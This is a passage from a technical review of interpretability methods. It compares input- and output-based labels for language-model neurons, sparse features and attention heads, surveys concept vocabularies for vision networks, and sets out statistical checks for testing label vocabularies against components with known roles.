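| | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
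| | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 37.2 |

Among the single methods, MaxAct always does best on the input test, often by a wide margin. The output-based methods usually do better than MaxAct on the output test, but by a smaller amount, except in GPT-2's residual stream, where MaxAct is slightly ahead. The margins of error are between two and three points, so several of the output differences could be noise.

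On the output test, MaxAct scores 35.1 for Gemma's MLP features and 34.0 for GPT-2's, which is hardly better than guessing. Descriptions of what activates these features barely help a judge recognise the effect of steering with them. TokenChange scores only 40.3 for Gemma, which a judge would get by recognising the effect of about one feature in ten and guessing for the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer with because MLP layers change the residual stream gradually.

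Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining all three methods gives the best results on both tests. The table supports this well for Gemma. In the other two models, combining the raw evidence always gives a better input score than any single method, but its output score is slightly below the best single method's for two of the three feature types. Joining the finished descriptions usually improves the output score, but gives a lower input score than MaxAct in four of the five cases.

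The improvement on the input test may be partly due to longer descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that more detail gives the sentence-writing model a better chance of including at least one activating token, which is enough to pass. EleutherAI had found no significant improvement when it gave its labelling model extra information, including the tokens that a feature promotes. Its score instead tested whether a model could use the description to pick out the activating texts.

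Each method also has an advantage on the test that resembles it. TokenChange and the output test both amplify a feature. TokenChange then lists the tokens whose scores rise, while the output test checks whether the resulting text fits the description, so output-based methods were likely to do somewhat better on that test. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features and found the same overall pattern, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than expected from the automatic test.

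The study also included 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. On the input test, MaxAct scored 85.6, VocabProj 71.2 and TokenChange 74.0. These scores are not comparable with the ones in the table. A neuron has some activation on almost any text, so an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. The same description would usually fail for a learned feature, because the feature would be at zero on both sets of sentences.

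The best input score for the neurons, 89.8, came from a more elaborate version of MaxAct that writes several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that this version still did worse than the output-based methods on the output test.

### Features with no visible trigger

Some features have no clear pattern in their activating texts. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a family of open models, that activates on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The labelling model could find nothing in common among them. When it also received the tokens that the feature promotes, which included "her", "she" and "herself", it correctly concluded that the feature promotes female pronouns. (An input-based score can't confirm this label, because knowing what the feature promotes doesn't reveal when it activates.)

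This problem seems fairly common. *automating interpretability with agents* reviews explanations of 50 features and classifies 19 as failures. In 7 of these, the feature appeared to be best described by its output, but the explanation did not describe it that way.

An extreme case is a "dead" feature, one that never activates on the texts used for labelling. MaxAct can't describe such a feature because it needs activating texts, which VocabProj and TokenChange don't require. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that a public database listed as dead. For each, they built 1,600 short prompts from the output-based descriptions and the tokens those descriptions were based on. In the residual stream, 491 features (reported as 62%) activated on at least one of their prompts, as did 85 (9.1%) in the MLP layers.

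One revived feature had the output-based description "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A sentence about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying it made the model write about games.

In this case, the output tokens were a good guide to the input. But for 73% of the revived features, the successful prompt was a start-of-text marker followed by one token. That shows the feature can activate, but not that it does anything in real text. A comparison with randomly chosen tokens is also needed to show how many features 1,600 attempts would revive without the descriptions.

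### Where output tokens fail as a vocabulary

As with attention heads, output tokens describe early layers poorly because those layers affect the prediction mostly through later ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that VocabProj did worst on the output test in early layers and improved with depth.

TokenChange can in principle detect these indirect effects, and it does somewhat better than VocabProj on the MLP features of Gemma and Llama. But it averages over random passages, so it can miss an effect that depends on context. For example, a feature that helps the model choose between two names might have no consistent effect on passages without names. Holding a feature at an unusually high value can also cause effects that its normal values never cause.

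Another problem is that a description such as "concepts related to war" could fit both a feature that raises the score of "war" and one that lowers it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the labelling model tokens from both ends of the list, and acknowledge that they did not distinguish promoted from suppressed concepts. Their output test is also poorly suited to features that suppress a concept. If a feature makes the model avoid the word "war", the judge has to notice that the word is missing, but it will probably also be missing from the texts for the two random features.

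Some neurons can both promote and suppress the same tokens. In Llama's MLP layers, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and switching the sign reverses its effect on the tokens' scores. The same list of tokens therefore describes two opposite effects, and which one applies depends on the input.

Features that track position are also hard to express as output tokens. This affects few learned features, since EleutherAI found that less than 0.1% of the features in any layer of GPT-2 were tied to absolute position.

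### WeightLens and CircuitLens

A feature can also be described by the other components it is connected to. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, do this with transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer, so each of its features has one direction that it reads, $e$, and another that it writes, $d$. If an earlier feature has activation $a$, its direct contribution to a later feature at the same position is approximately

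$$a\,(d_{\text{earlier}} \cdot e_{\text{later}})$$

The activation depends on the text, but the product in brackets is fixed by the weights. WeightLens, the first of the paper's two methods, uses these fixed connections to describe a feature:

1. It multiplies the feature's reading direction by the embedding of every token, and keeps tokens with exceptionally high scores as candidates.
2. It finds earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to this one, and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the candidates.
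3. It runs the model on each candidate and keeps only the tokens that really activate the feature.

This input-based description requires neither a large collection of text nor a second language model. WeightLens can also add the tokens that the feature promotes, as VocabProj does. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat this step as optional because the list of tokens can be noisy and they have no way to validate it.

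WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2 2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2 1B. In a comparison on Gemma, its descriptions predicted what would activate a feature as well as or better than descriptions based on activating texts. But features activated more often on texts that didn't fit the WeightLens descriptions than on texts that didn't fit the other descriptions. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is because many features depend on context, which a list of tokens leaves out. Where WeightLens found no description, those based on activating texts were also poor.

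The second method, CircuitLens, takes each text that activates a feature, calculates which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention heads, and hides the rest of the text from the labelling model. It also groups the texts by which heads and earlier features contributed, so that a feature with several causes gets a description for each cause. On average, it found about one group per feature in Gemma's first layer and 4.5 in layer 7.

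One feature in layer 12 activates on a wide range of words, and a list of them would not show what they have in common. The tokens that contribute to its activation through attention include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned.

To describe a feature's outputs, CircuitLens has the model generate 15 more tokens and calculates how much the feature contributed to each. One feature in layer 21 activates on words such as "on" and certain verbs, and contributes to phrases like "the basis of" and "based on", sometimes several words later. VocabProj gives a single list of tokens, so it can't show how the model produces such a phrase token by token. Features in early layers rarely contributed directly to any of the 15 tokens.

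The descriptions from both methods and the baseline descriptions that Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested are all poor guides to steering. Changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect, which they attribute partly to redundancy in the model. They suggest intervening on groups of features or whole circuits instead. If they are right, even a perfect output-based label for one feature would not be enough to steer the model.

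### Describing an MLP layer by its operations

Learned features split a general operation into many special cases, as with the succession features in GPT-2 small. If an MLP layer added 3 to a digit, describing this would take ten features, one for each digit, and none of their labels would mention addition.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose a replacement for transcoders, known as MOLT, whose units are transformations. In simplified form, the layer's output is

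$$\mathrm{MOLT}(x) = \sum_t g_t(x)\, M_t\, x$$

Each $M_t$ is a matrix, and the number $g_t(x)$ determines whether that matrix is active and how strongly. Only a few matrices are active at a time. If a model represents the ten digits as evenly spaced points on a circle, a matrix that rotates the circle by three steps turns 0 into 3, 1 into 4 and 8 into 1. A single unit could then perform the whole operation (apart from the carry) and be labeled "add 3".

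The description must still cover the inputs, because $g_t$ determines when the operation applies. Someone also has to examine what the matrix does to many different inputs before calling it "add 3", and might find that it adds 3 only to some numbers.

The evidence for MOLT is limited, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary update with many incomplete results. Researchers could test MOLT on the small transformers that Huang and colleagues turned into RASP programs, because some of these models' MLP layers perform known operations, such as comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets.

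### From neurons to attention heads

The argument for output-based descriptions applies to heads at least as strongly as to neurons, since a name mover and a negative name mover can attend to the same names with opposite effects. However, the procedures for describing neurons are harder to apply to heads.

Because a neuron always writes in one direction, one list of tokens can describe its direct effect on the prediction. A name mover head makes "Mary" more likely in one sentence and "John" more likely in another, so VocabProj has no single direction to project. MAPS therefore describes whole heads with pairs of tokens.

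TokenChange would also fail to show what a copying head does. Suppose a head raises the score of whichever token it attends to by 5, and an experimenter doubles its output over 32 passages of 32 tokens. A token that the head copies at only one of the 1,024 positions would gain about 0.005 on average, so the resulting list would mostly reflect which tokens the head happened to copy often. To detect copying, the experimenter would have to compare each change with the token the head attended to at that position.

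Even MaxAct needs changes to work on attention heads. Ranking texts by a neuron's activation is easy because the neuron has one activation at each position. A head instead has an attention weight for every pair of positions, and its output can be small even when a weight is large.

Output tokens also describe less of what heads do, because half of the heads in the name-sentence circuit mainly pass signals to later components. Position hardly matters for learned features, but it is central to some heads, such as previous-token heads.

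Learned features of attention output have fixed directions, so all three procedures apply to them directly. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested only neurons and features of the residual stream and MLP layers, so their scores are not evidence about heads and do not directly support Chouman and colleagues' advice to describe heads by routing concepts.

Neo and colleagues (2024) describe heads through the neurons they affect. As Feldhus and Kopf explain, the method starts with a neuron that promotes a particular token, finds prompts that strongly activate it, and identifies the heads responsible for the activation. GPT-4 then writes an explanation of those heads. The neuron's fixed output serves as a reference point, but each explanation covers only what a head does for that neuron on those prompts.

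## Concept lists for vision networks

Fixed concept lists for labelling neurons come from research on image networks. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning each layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at every position. A classifier has to tell kinds of image apart, such as dogs and trucks, and the filters in its last layers feed almost directly into the scores for those kinds. Names of objects and categories are therefore a good first guess for what these filters respond to. The guess is weaker for early layers, which respond to lines, stripes, textures and colours, as *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) notes.

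Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, uses pictures in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept. It keeps only the strongest 0.5% of a filter's activations, which leaves a mask of active pixels $A$, and compares the mask with the pixels $C$ marked for a concept. The matching score is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

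If the mask covers 100 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score for "lamp" is 60/240, or 0.25. The filter's label is the concept with the highest score.

CLIP-Dissect, from 2023, needs no marked pictures. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to estimate how well each word on a list fits each picture. The usual list is the 20,000 most common English words. Its matching score is a form of pointwise mutual information, which in simplified form is

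$$\log p(c \mid B) - \lambda \log p(c)$$

Here $B$ is the set of images that activate the neuron most, $p(c \mid B)$ measures how well concept $c$ fits them, and $p(c)$ measures how well it fits images in general. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for words like "object" that fit almost anything.

Both methods describe only a neuron's strongest activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measures how much this leaves out in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect relies on account for only 1.5% of an average neuron's total effect on the network's accuracy and loss. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to snowmobiles and skiing, and both older methods miss its weaker response to dogs.

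### Three lists for the same neurons

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of a few concepts. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image contains concept $c_i$. SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, estimates these probabilities. To score a description, a different SigLIP model predicts the neuron's activations on 10,000 new images from the description alone, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.

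They tried three concept lists on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Concept list | Concepts | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class names, Network Dissection's labels and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.377 |
| Most common English words | 20,000 | 0.356 |
| ImageNet class names only | 1,000 | 0.338 |

The differences between the lists are fairly small. When Oikarinen and Weng kept the mixed list but estimated the probabilities with an older CLIP model, the score fell to 0.324, a bigger drop than either change of list caused. Even the best list, with a correlation of 0.377, accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones. The descriptions from the mixed list scored 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better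 than using the neuron's average activation and 1 is a perfect replacement.

A longer list can do worse if it lacks the right words. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the list of 20,000 common words leaves out some of the precise class names that describe ImageNet pictures well. For example, their description of one neuron includes "Newfoundland dog", which can't appear on a list of single words.

They also suggest that the longer list is noisier. Each extra word is another chance for an accidental match. Suppose none of the words is related to a neuron, and their scores vary independently and follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 words would typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20,000 about 4.0. A word that really describes the neuron has to score higher than the best accidental match, so a weak but real match could rank first on the short list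 but not on the long one.

The best list also depends on the layer. Descriptions made from ImageNet's own labels, including broader categories such as "mammal", scored 0.292 in the last hidden layer but only 0.101 in an early one. Scores for the mixed list fell less steeply, from 0.377 to 0.231. This fits the idea that describing early filters requires words for things other than categories, but the two sets of descriptions also relied on different methods for determining which concepts an image contains. Oikarinen and Weng attribute part of the decline to their scoring model, which works on whole images and can't predict where in an image a filter responds.

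### Concept induction on two collections of scenes

Concept induction searches for a logical expression that separates two sets of examples. For each neuron, Dalal and colleagues collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. The program looked for categories that fit the first set and not the second, and ranked them by coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{active images that fit} + \text{inactive images that do not fit}}{\text{all images in both sets}}$$

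The categories came from a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia concepts. But images were linked to the hierarchy only through the objects annotators had named in them, so the usable vocabulary consisted only of those objects and the broader categories above them.

To check a label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and ran the network on the results. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of the images activated the neuron. One neuron received the label "crosswalk", and 88.7% of the crosswalk images activated it, compared with 28.9% of the images found with other labels. Another candidate for the same neuron, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, but only 48% of the images found with it activated the neuron. Bushes presumably often appear beside crosswalks in the original photographs. A longer list contains more concepts that merely appear alongside the one that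 activates the neuron, and testing on new images is the only way to identify them.

The original study used the ADE20K collection of scenes. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure on another collection, SUN2012. They report 32 confirmed neurons out of 64, compared with 19 for ADE20K. However, the 19 includes only neurons that also passed a later statistical test, and the two runs differed in much more than their concepts.

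| | ADE20K | SUN2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet50V2 | InceptionV3 |
| Accuracy on validation images | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Images for training and validation | 6,187 | 3,157 |
| Images used to record activations | 1,370 | 793 |
| Scene class found only in this run | Conference room | Snowy mountain |
| Confirmed neurons, out of 64 | 20 | 32 |
| Confirmed neurons that also passed the statistical test | 19 | 29 |
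| Different labels among the confirmed neurons | 19 | 24 |

Both runs used a Wikipedia hierarchy, and only the annotated objects that linked images to it differed. The result therefore shows that the procedure works on a second network and collection, which is what Sen Sarma and colleagues wanted to find out, but it can't show that SUN2012 has better concepts. The choice of scenes clearly affected the labels, because six of the 32 confirmed neurons are labeled "snowy mountain" and a seventh is labeled "snow, mountain".

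The criterion for confirmation is also lenient because it ignores how often a neuron responds to other things. The neuron labelled "fence" was active on 98.8% of the fence images, but also on 77.9% of the images found with other labels.

Dalal and colleagues compared three labelling methods more closely by applying each to the same 64 neurons. Concept induction produced confirmed labels for 20 neurons, with 19 different labels among them. CLIP-Dissect, with its 20,000 words, did so for 8 neurons, with 5 different labels. GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in active and inactive images and answered in its own words, labelled the most neurons successfully, 27, but used only 14 different labels. The network and images were the same each time, but each vocabulary came with its own search method, so the vocabularies alone may not explain the differences.

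### Filters named after the classifier's own classes

Chouman and colleagues, who replaced grammatical labels with routing labels for GPT-2's attention heads, also tested their catalogue on a small image classifier. The network has 224 filters in three layers and sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as dog, cat, ship and truck. The concept list was those ten class names.

Many filters respond to more than one class. One filter in the third layer has a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. If someone amplified every filter with some response to cats, this one would make "dog" more likely, and Chouman and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. They therefore selected only filters whose strongest class was the target. (The formula they print for selectivity gives a filter the same value for every class, so they must have ranked the classes in some other way.)

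The first test checked whether multiplying the outputs of eight selected filters by 30, 50 or 70 would change the network's prediction from one class to another. With 90 ordered pairs of classes and three multipliers, there were 270 trials. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target class and the target's probability rose by more than 0.1. The second test set the eight filters for a class to zero and measured accuracy on images of that class that the network had classified correctly.

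| Filters | Predictions flipped by amplifying | Accuracy lost by removing |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest class is the target | 76.3% | 38.3 points |
| Ranked by selectivity for the target alone | 58.9% | Not given |
| Random | 6.7% | 3.6 points |

Multiplying a filter's output by 30 or more takes it far outside its normal range, but amplifying random filters this much rarely produces the target class. The removal test is closer to normal operation. Without the eight filters, the network still classified 61.7% of the images correctly, so other filters must also carry much of the information. Showing that the dog filters are specific to dogs would also require measuring how removing them affects the other nine classes.

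Chouman and colleagues chose the filters by what activates them, and this predicted the filters' effect on the answer quite well. Input-based descriptions predicted the effects of MLP features in Gemma-2 2B and GPT-2 small much less well. The image classifier is an easier case because the same words describe its inputs and outputs. "Dog" describes both the pictures that activate a filter and the score that the filter raises, so someone labelling the filter by its inputs or by its effects would probably choose the same word.

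The experiment therefore gives little guidance on whether labels should be based on inputs or outputs when the two differ. It also can't show that class names are the best vocabulary for these filters, because Chouman and colleagues tested no other list.

Some filters do seem to need words other than the ten class names. One first-layer filter has average activations of 0.154 for cars, 0.142 for frogs and 0.138 for trucks. Chouman and colleagues describe it as a general detector of low-level features, but their automatically written advice is still to amplify it "to enhance automobile/frog detection", because the list of ten classes contains no better description.

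The researchers could not change the class from aeroplane to car or from ship to truck, even with stronger amplification and different images. Filters selective for aeroplanes also responded strongly to cars, and the researchers suggest that both classes involve metallic surfaces and geometric shapes. "Metallic surface" might describe such a filter better than either class name.

### Concepts drawn from attention heads

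Researchers can also build the list from the components they want to describe. In *DeAR*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for the attention heads in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder. They wanted to know which heads specialise in one visual attribute so that they could adapt CLIP to new tasks without damaging its general abilities.

The first step was to rank phrases for each head using an existing method called TEXTSPAN. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so each phrase has a direction that can be compared with a head's output. TEXTSPAN searches for the phrases that account for most of the variation in that output across many images. One head's phrases are about colours, such as "Image with a yellow color", and another's are about places, such as "Photo taken in Barcelona". These phrases describe the head's output, so they don't show which parts of the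 image it attends to.

A second model then turned the phrases from all the heads into vectors, and a clustering program grouped phrases with similar meanings. It found 12 groups, including animals, emotions and photographic styles. Ma and colleagues kept five that were common, distinct and useful for recognising images: colour, shape, texture, object and location. The final list therefore depends partly on their judgement and on the phrases given to TEXTSPAN, which can only rank those phrases.

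To measure how specialised a head is, DeAR assigns each of its phrases to the nearest group. If $P_j$ is the share of phrases in group $j$, the head's concept entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log_2 P_j$$

A head whose phrases all belong to one group scores 0, and one whose phrases are spread evenly over five groups scores 2.32. Ma and colleagues call low-scoring heads "attribute heads", high-scoring heads "generalization heads", and those in between "mixed".

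The mixed category at least avoids forcing a single attribute onto every head, but it can hide different kinds of mixture. Take three invented heads with 20 phrases each:

| Phrases in each group | Concept entropy |
|---|---|
| 18 colour, 1 shape, 1 texture | 0.57 |
| 10 colour, 10 location | 1.00 |
| 16 colour, 1 in each of the other four groups | 1.12 |

The second head has two clear roles, while the third has one main role and some stray phrases. The two heads have almost the same score, so only the full list of shares would distinguish them.

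Reducing the list to five attributes can also hide a specialised head. Ma and colleagues mention heads for text and numbers, which are not among the five. If each of such a head's phrases had to go to the nearest attribute, the phrases could end up spread across several, making a very specialised head look general.

### Class neurons as an answer key

The roles of the neurons in an image classifier's final layer are known without any interpretability research. Each neuron gives the score for one class, so the neuron for "goldfish" should be labeled "goldfish". These neurons can serve as a reference set, like the documented attention heads in GPT-2 small.

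Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, labeled neurons without a fixed list of concepts. They tested their method on the first 100 class neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they took the 50 images that activated it most, chose 36 that resembled one another, and arranged them in a grid. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then named what the images had in common. The method gave an interpretable label for 99 of the 100 neurons, compared with 11 for FALCON, an earlier method that takes its words from image captions.

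An interpretable label is not always the name of the class, as some of the published examples show:

| Class the neuron scores | Label |
|---|---|
| Goldfish | Goldfish |
| Great white shark | Sharks |
| Tiger shark | Sharks |
| Hammerhead | Sharks |
| Electric ray | Spotted creatures |
| Tench | People holding fish |
| Harvestman | Spiders |

Hoang and colleagues accept a broader category or a related concept as a good label, which is reasonable for a quick description. But the label "sharks" doesn't distinguish three neurons from one another, and a harvestman looks like a spider but isn't one. A recovery test that required exact names would give a result much lower than 99.

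Even a class neuron can have different input-based and output-based descriptions. The neuron for the tench, a freshwater fish, raises the score for "tench", but the photographs that activate it most apparently show anglers with their catch. "People holding fish" may therefore describe its inputs more accurately than the class name does, but this label would count as a mistake because the answer key records only the neuron's output role.

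Success on class neurons may not carry over to hidden layers, because training assigns each class neuron one role that already has a name. Hidden neurons have no assigned role, and one may respond to several unrelated things, like the neuron for skiing and dogs, or to a texture that no class name describes. If a method chooses from a fixed list of class names, that list is certain to include the right answer for every neuron in the final layer. But in Oikarinen and Weng's comparison, which looked at neurons just one layer earlier in the same type of network, the class names scored lowest of the three lists.

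## How to test a vocabulary on known components before labelling a whole model

The class neurons of an image classifier and the documented heads of GPT-2 small can both serve as an answer key, but a good score against either is easy to misread. In the GPT-2 small trial, the text and the measure of strength changed along with the vocabulary, and two of the new concepts came from the studies that supplied the answers. Chouman and colleagues sensibly conclude that a vocabulary should be tried on a small reference set before labelling everything, but the test needs more controls than theirs had.

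### Six steps

1. Choose reference components for every role the vocabulary claims to express, with several per role where the literature has them. An entry with no matching component goes untested. As far as the published head numbers show, this happened to "previous token" in the GPT-2 small trial, although heads 2.2 and 4.11 were available.
2. Before computing any scores, write down the texts, the measure, the cut-off, and a table of which concept counts as correct for which role. Any of these, if left open, gives a researcher room to turn a miss into a success afterwards. The table also exposes gaps early. Anyone filling in the row for S-inhibition heads would have noticed that none of the four routing concepts fits them.
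3. Add components that should fail, such as heads whose documented role the vocabulary has no word for, and heads with random weights like those in the MAPS study. Otherwise a vocabulary that fits everything looks as good as one that fits the right things. A handful of controls is not enough. If none of 10 passes, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit), and with none of 50 it could be 6%.
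4. Score blind. The person or program that labels a head should not know its number or its documented role, because both can influence a borderline decision. A language model may have read the papers that documented the heads, so it should receive the measurements under a random identifier.
5. Inspect every miss. The vocabulary may lack a word, the text or the measure may have hidden the behaviour, or the key may be wrong, and each problem needs a different repair. On name sentences alone, head 5.8 would miss the cut-off for "induction target", and the remedy would be different text, not a new concept. For head 11.2, which the key calls a backup name mover although it mostly favours the wrong name, the remedy might be to correct the key.
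6. Confirm the final vocabulary on components or models that played no part in choosing it. After the fifth step, the vocabulary fits the reference set partly because someone adjusted it to fit. Holding out single heads does not solve this, because a concept that fits head 5.5 will fit head 6.9 almost automatically. Whole roles, or the documented heads of another model such as GPT-2 medium, make a better second test.

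### How many heads would pass by luck

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all the heads in a model reach the cut-off on at least one concept, and that the 16 reference heads are no different from the rest. The number of reference heads that pass then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 13 or more is

$$P(X \ge 13) = \sum_{k=13}^{16} \binom{16}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{16-k}$$

If half of all heads pass, the 65,536 possible patterns of passes and failures among 16 heads are equally likely. Of these, 560 have exactly 13 passes, 120 have 14, 16 have 15, and one has 16, so the chance of at least 13 passes is 697 in 65,536, or 1.1%. If 70% of all heads pass, the probabilities of 13, 14, 15 and 16 passes are 0.146, 0.073, 0.023 and 0.003, so the chance of at least 13 is about 25%.

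| Share of all heads that pass | Chance that 13 or more of 16 pass |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% |

A result of 13 out of 16 could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many of the other 128 heads also passed. Chouman and colleagues do not report that number alongside their two counts. A high pass rate is possible because each head has as many chances to pass as there are concepts. If each of four concepts independently matched 26% of heads, 70% of heads would pass on at least one. With 48 concepts, each would need to match only 2.5% of heads to produce the same pass rate.

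Requiring each head to pass on the concept that matches its role makes success by luck much less likely. If 26% of heads pass on each concept, the chance of 13 or more successes falls to about six in a million. Using the table of roles and concepts from the second step therefore does more to rule out luck than adding a few reference heads would.

The sample is also small. An exact 95% interval contains every underlying recovery rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

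| Recovered | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 16 | 19% | 4.0% to 45.6% |
| 13 of 16 | 81% | 54.4% to 96.0% |

If the true pass rate were 54.4%, the lower limit, 13 or more of 16 heads would pass 2.5% of the time. The two intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the runs is probably not due to sampling alone. But the second vocabulary might recover little more than half of a larger set of similar heads. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat the heads as independent, although the four S-inhibition heads, for example, do nearly the same thing.

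Anyone who reports a recovery rate should therefore also report the pass rate among all the other heads. This requires no new measurements if the program has already measured every head. A recovery rate of 13 of 16 (81%) is clearly different from a pass rate of 40 of the other 128 heads (31%), but not from 90 of them (70%).

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* shows why it helps to know how often a result would occur by chance. It tests 28,512 possible connections between GPT-2's heads and keeps 1,051, using a procedure meant to limit false connections to about 5% of those kept. An algorithm then divides the heads into five groups by their connections, and one group, with 30 heads, contains all five induction heads. A random set of 30 heads would contain all five about once in 3,400 draws, though the chance that at least one of five groups would do so is somewhat higher. The same group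 contains two of the three name movers, which shows that a group of connected heads need not share a single role.

### Testing the measure itself

A recovery test also depends on the formula that scores how well a concept fits a component, and some common formulas can't distinguish a correct label from one that is much too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) begins with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only on the three pets. Recall is the share of activating pictures that match the label, and precision is the share of matching pictures that activate the neuron.

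| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all have perfect precision. Only intersection over union ranks "pet" above all the others.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe two checks for any formula that scores how well a concept matches a neuron. They start with the correct concept for a neuron and a list of the inputs that show it. In the missing-labels check, they delete each label with a probability of one half, which imitates a concept that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they add the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which imitates a concept that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They require a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from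 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

They ran the checks on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly and on real neurons in eight settings. These covered image and language models, and included hidden neurons, final-layer neurons, neurons trained to represent named concepts, and the outputs of simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Most of the 18 formulas failed at least one check:

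| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Pass both | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1 score, intersection over union, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Fail with missing labels | Precision, difference in mean activation, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC |
| Fail with extra labels | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on a sample rich in strong activations |
| Fail both | Accuracy, rank correlation |
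| Inconclusive | The pointwise mutual information used by CLIP-Dissect, inverse AUPRC |

(The F1 score combines precision and recall. AUC measures how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones, and the inverse versions swap the roles of concept and neuron.)

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron activates on 5 of 10,000 inputs, and a label fits those 5 and 5 others. The label is wrong half the time it applies, yet accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, too little to count as a drop, while intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. When a concept appears in more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall passes the extra-labels check in simulation. Learned features are designed to activate rarely, so the results for rare concepts are the ones that apply to them.

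Correlation passes both checks on a uniform sample but fails when half of the sample comes from the neuron's strongest activations, as in the scoring method that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. Such a sample contains few inputs that fit the label without activating the neuron, so it rarely reveals that a label is too broad.

Tests that start from the label have the opposite weakness, because they can miss other inputs that activate the neuron. Dalal and colleagues checked each label on images they found by searching for that label. A neuron that responds to all cats would pass this test under the label "black cat", because the test would not include cats of other colours. Oikarinen and colleagues find the same problem in any test that relies only on newly generated examples of a concept.

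They then used neurons with known concepts, such as class neurons, to test how well each formula ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Cosine similarity passed the checks and came second with 0.87, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Precision failed a check but still scored 0.80, almost level with intersection over union at 0.81. Recall scored 0.67 and rank correlation 0.09.

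The study leaves out attention heads, which have no single activation to score. One can still apply the same reasoning by treating each pair of positions as an input and the attention weight as the activation. A share of attention then behaves like recall, since adding pairs to a concept can only raise it. Take an invented head that, at each position, puts 0.90 of its attention one token back, 0.05 two tokens back and the rest elsewhere:

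| Label | Share of attention | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Previous two tokens, equally | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The share favours the looser label, but the overlap measure that Hayes and colleagues use for their programs favours the better one, because a program has to spread its attention over every position it selects.

To repeat the comparison between grammatical and routing labels with everything else held constant, researchers would need a measure that penalises breadth, such as overlap or correlation. "Mary" is a proper noun, so a name mover's share of attention on proper nouns can never be lower than its share on "Mary". If both concepts were on one list and the program picked the one with the larger share, "proper noun" would win or tie for every name mover. Correlation has its own bias, however, against heads that select one token among many of the same kind.

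### Answer keys built into the model

The documented roles of GPT-2 heads are conclusions from earlier studies and may be incomplete or wrong. To test labels against roles that are certain, researchers can build a model from an algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into the weights of a working model.

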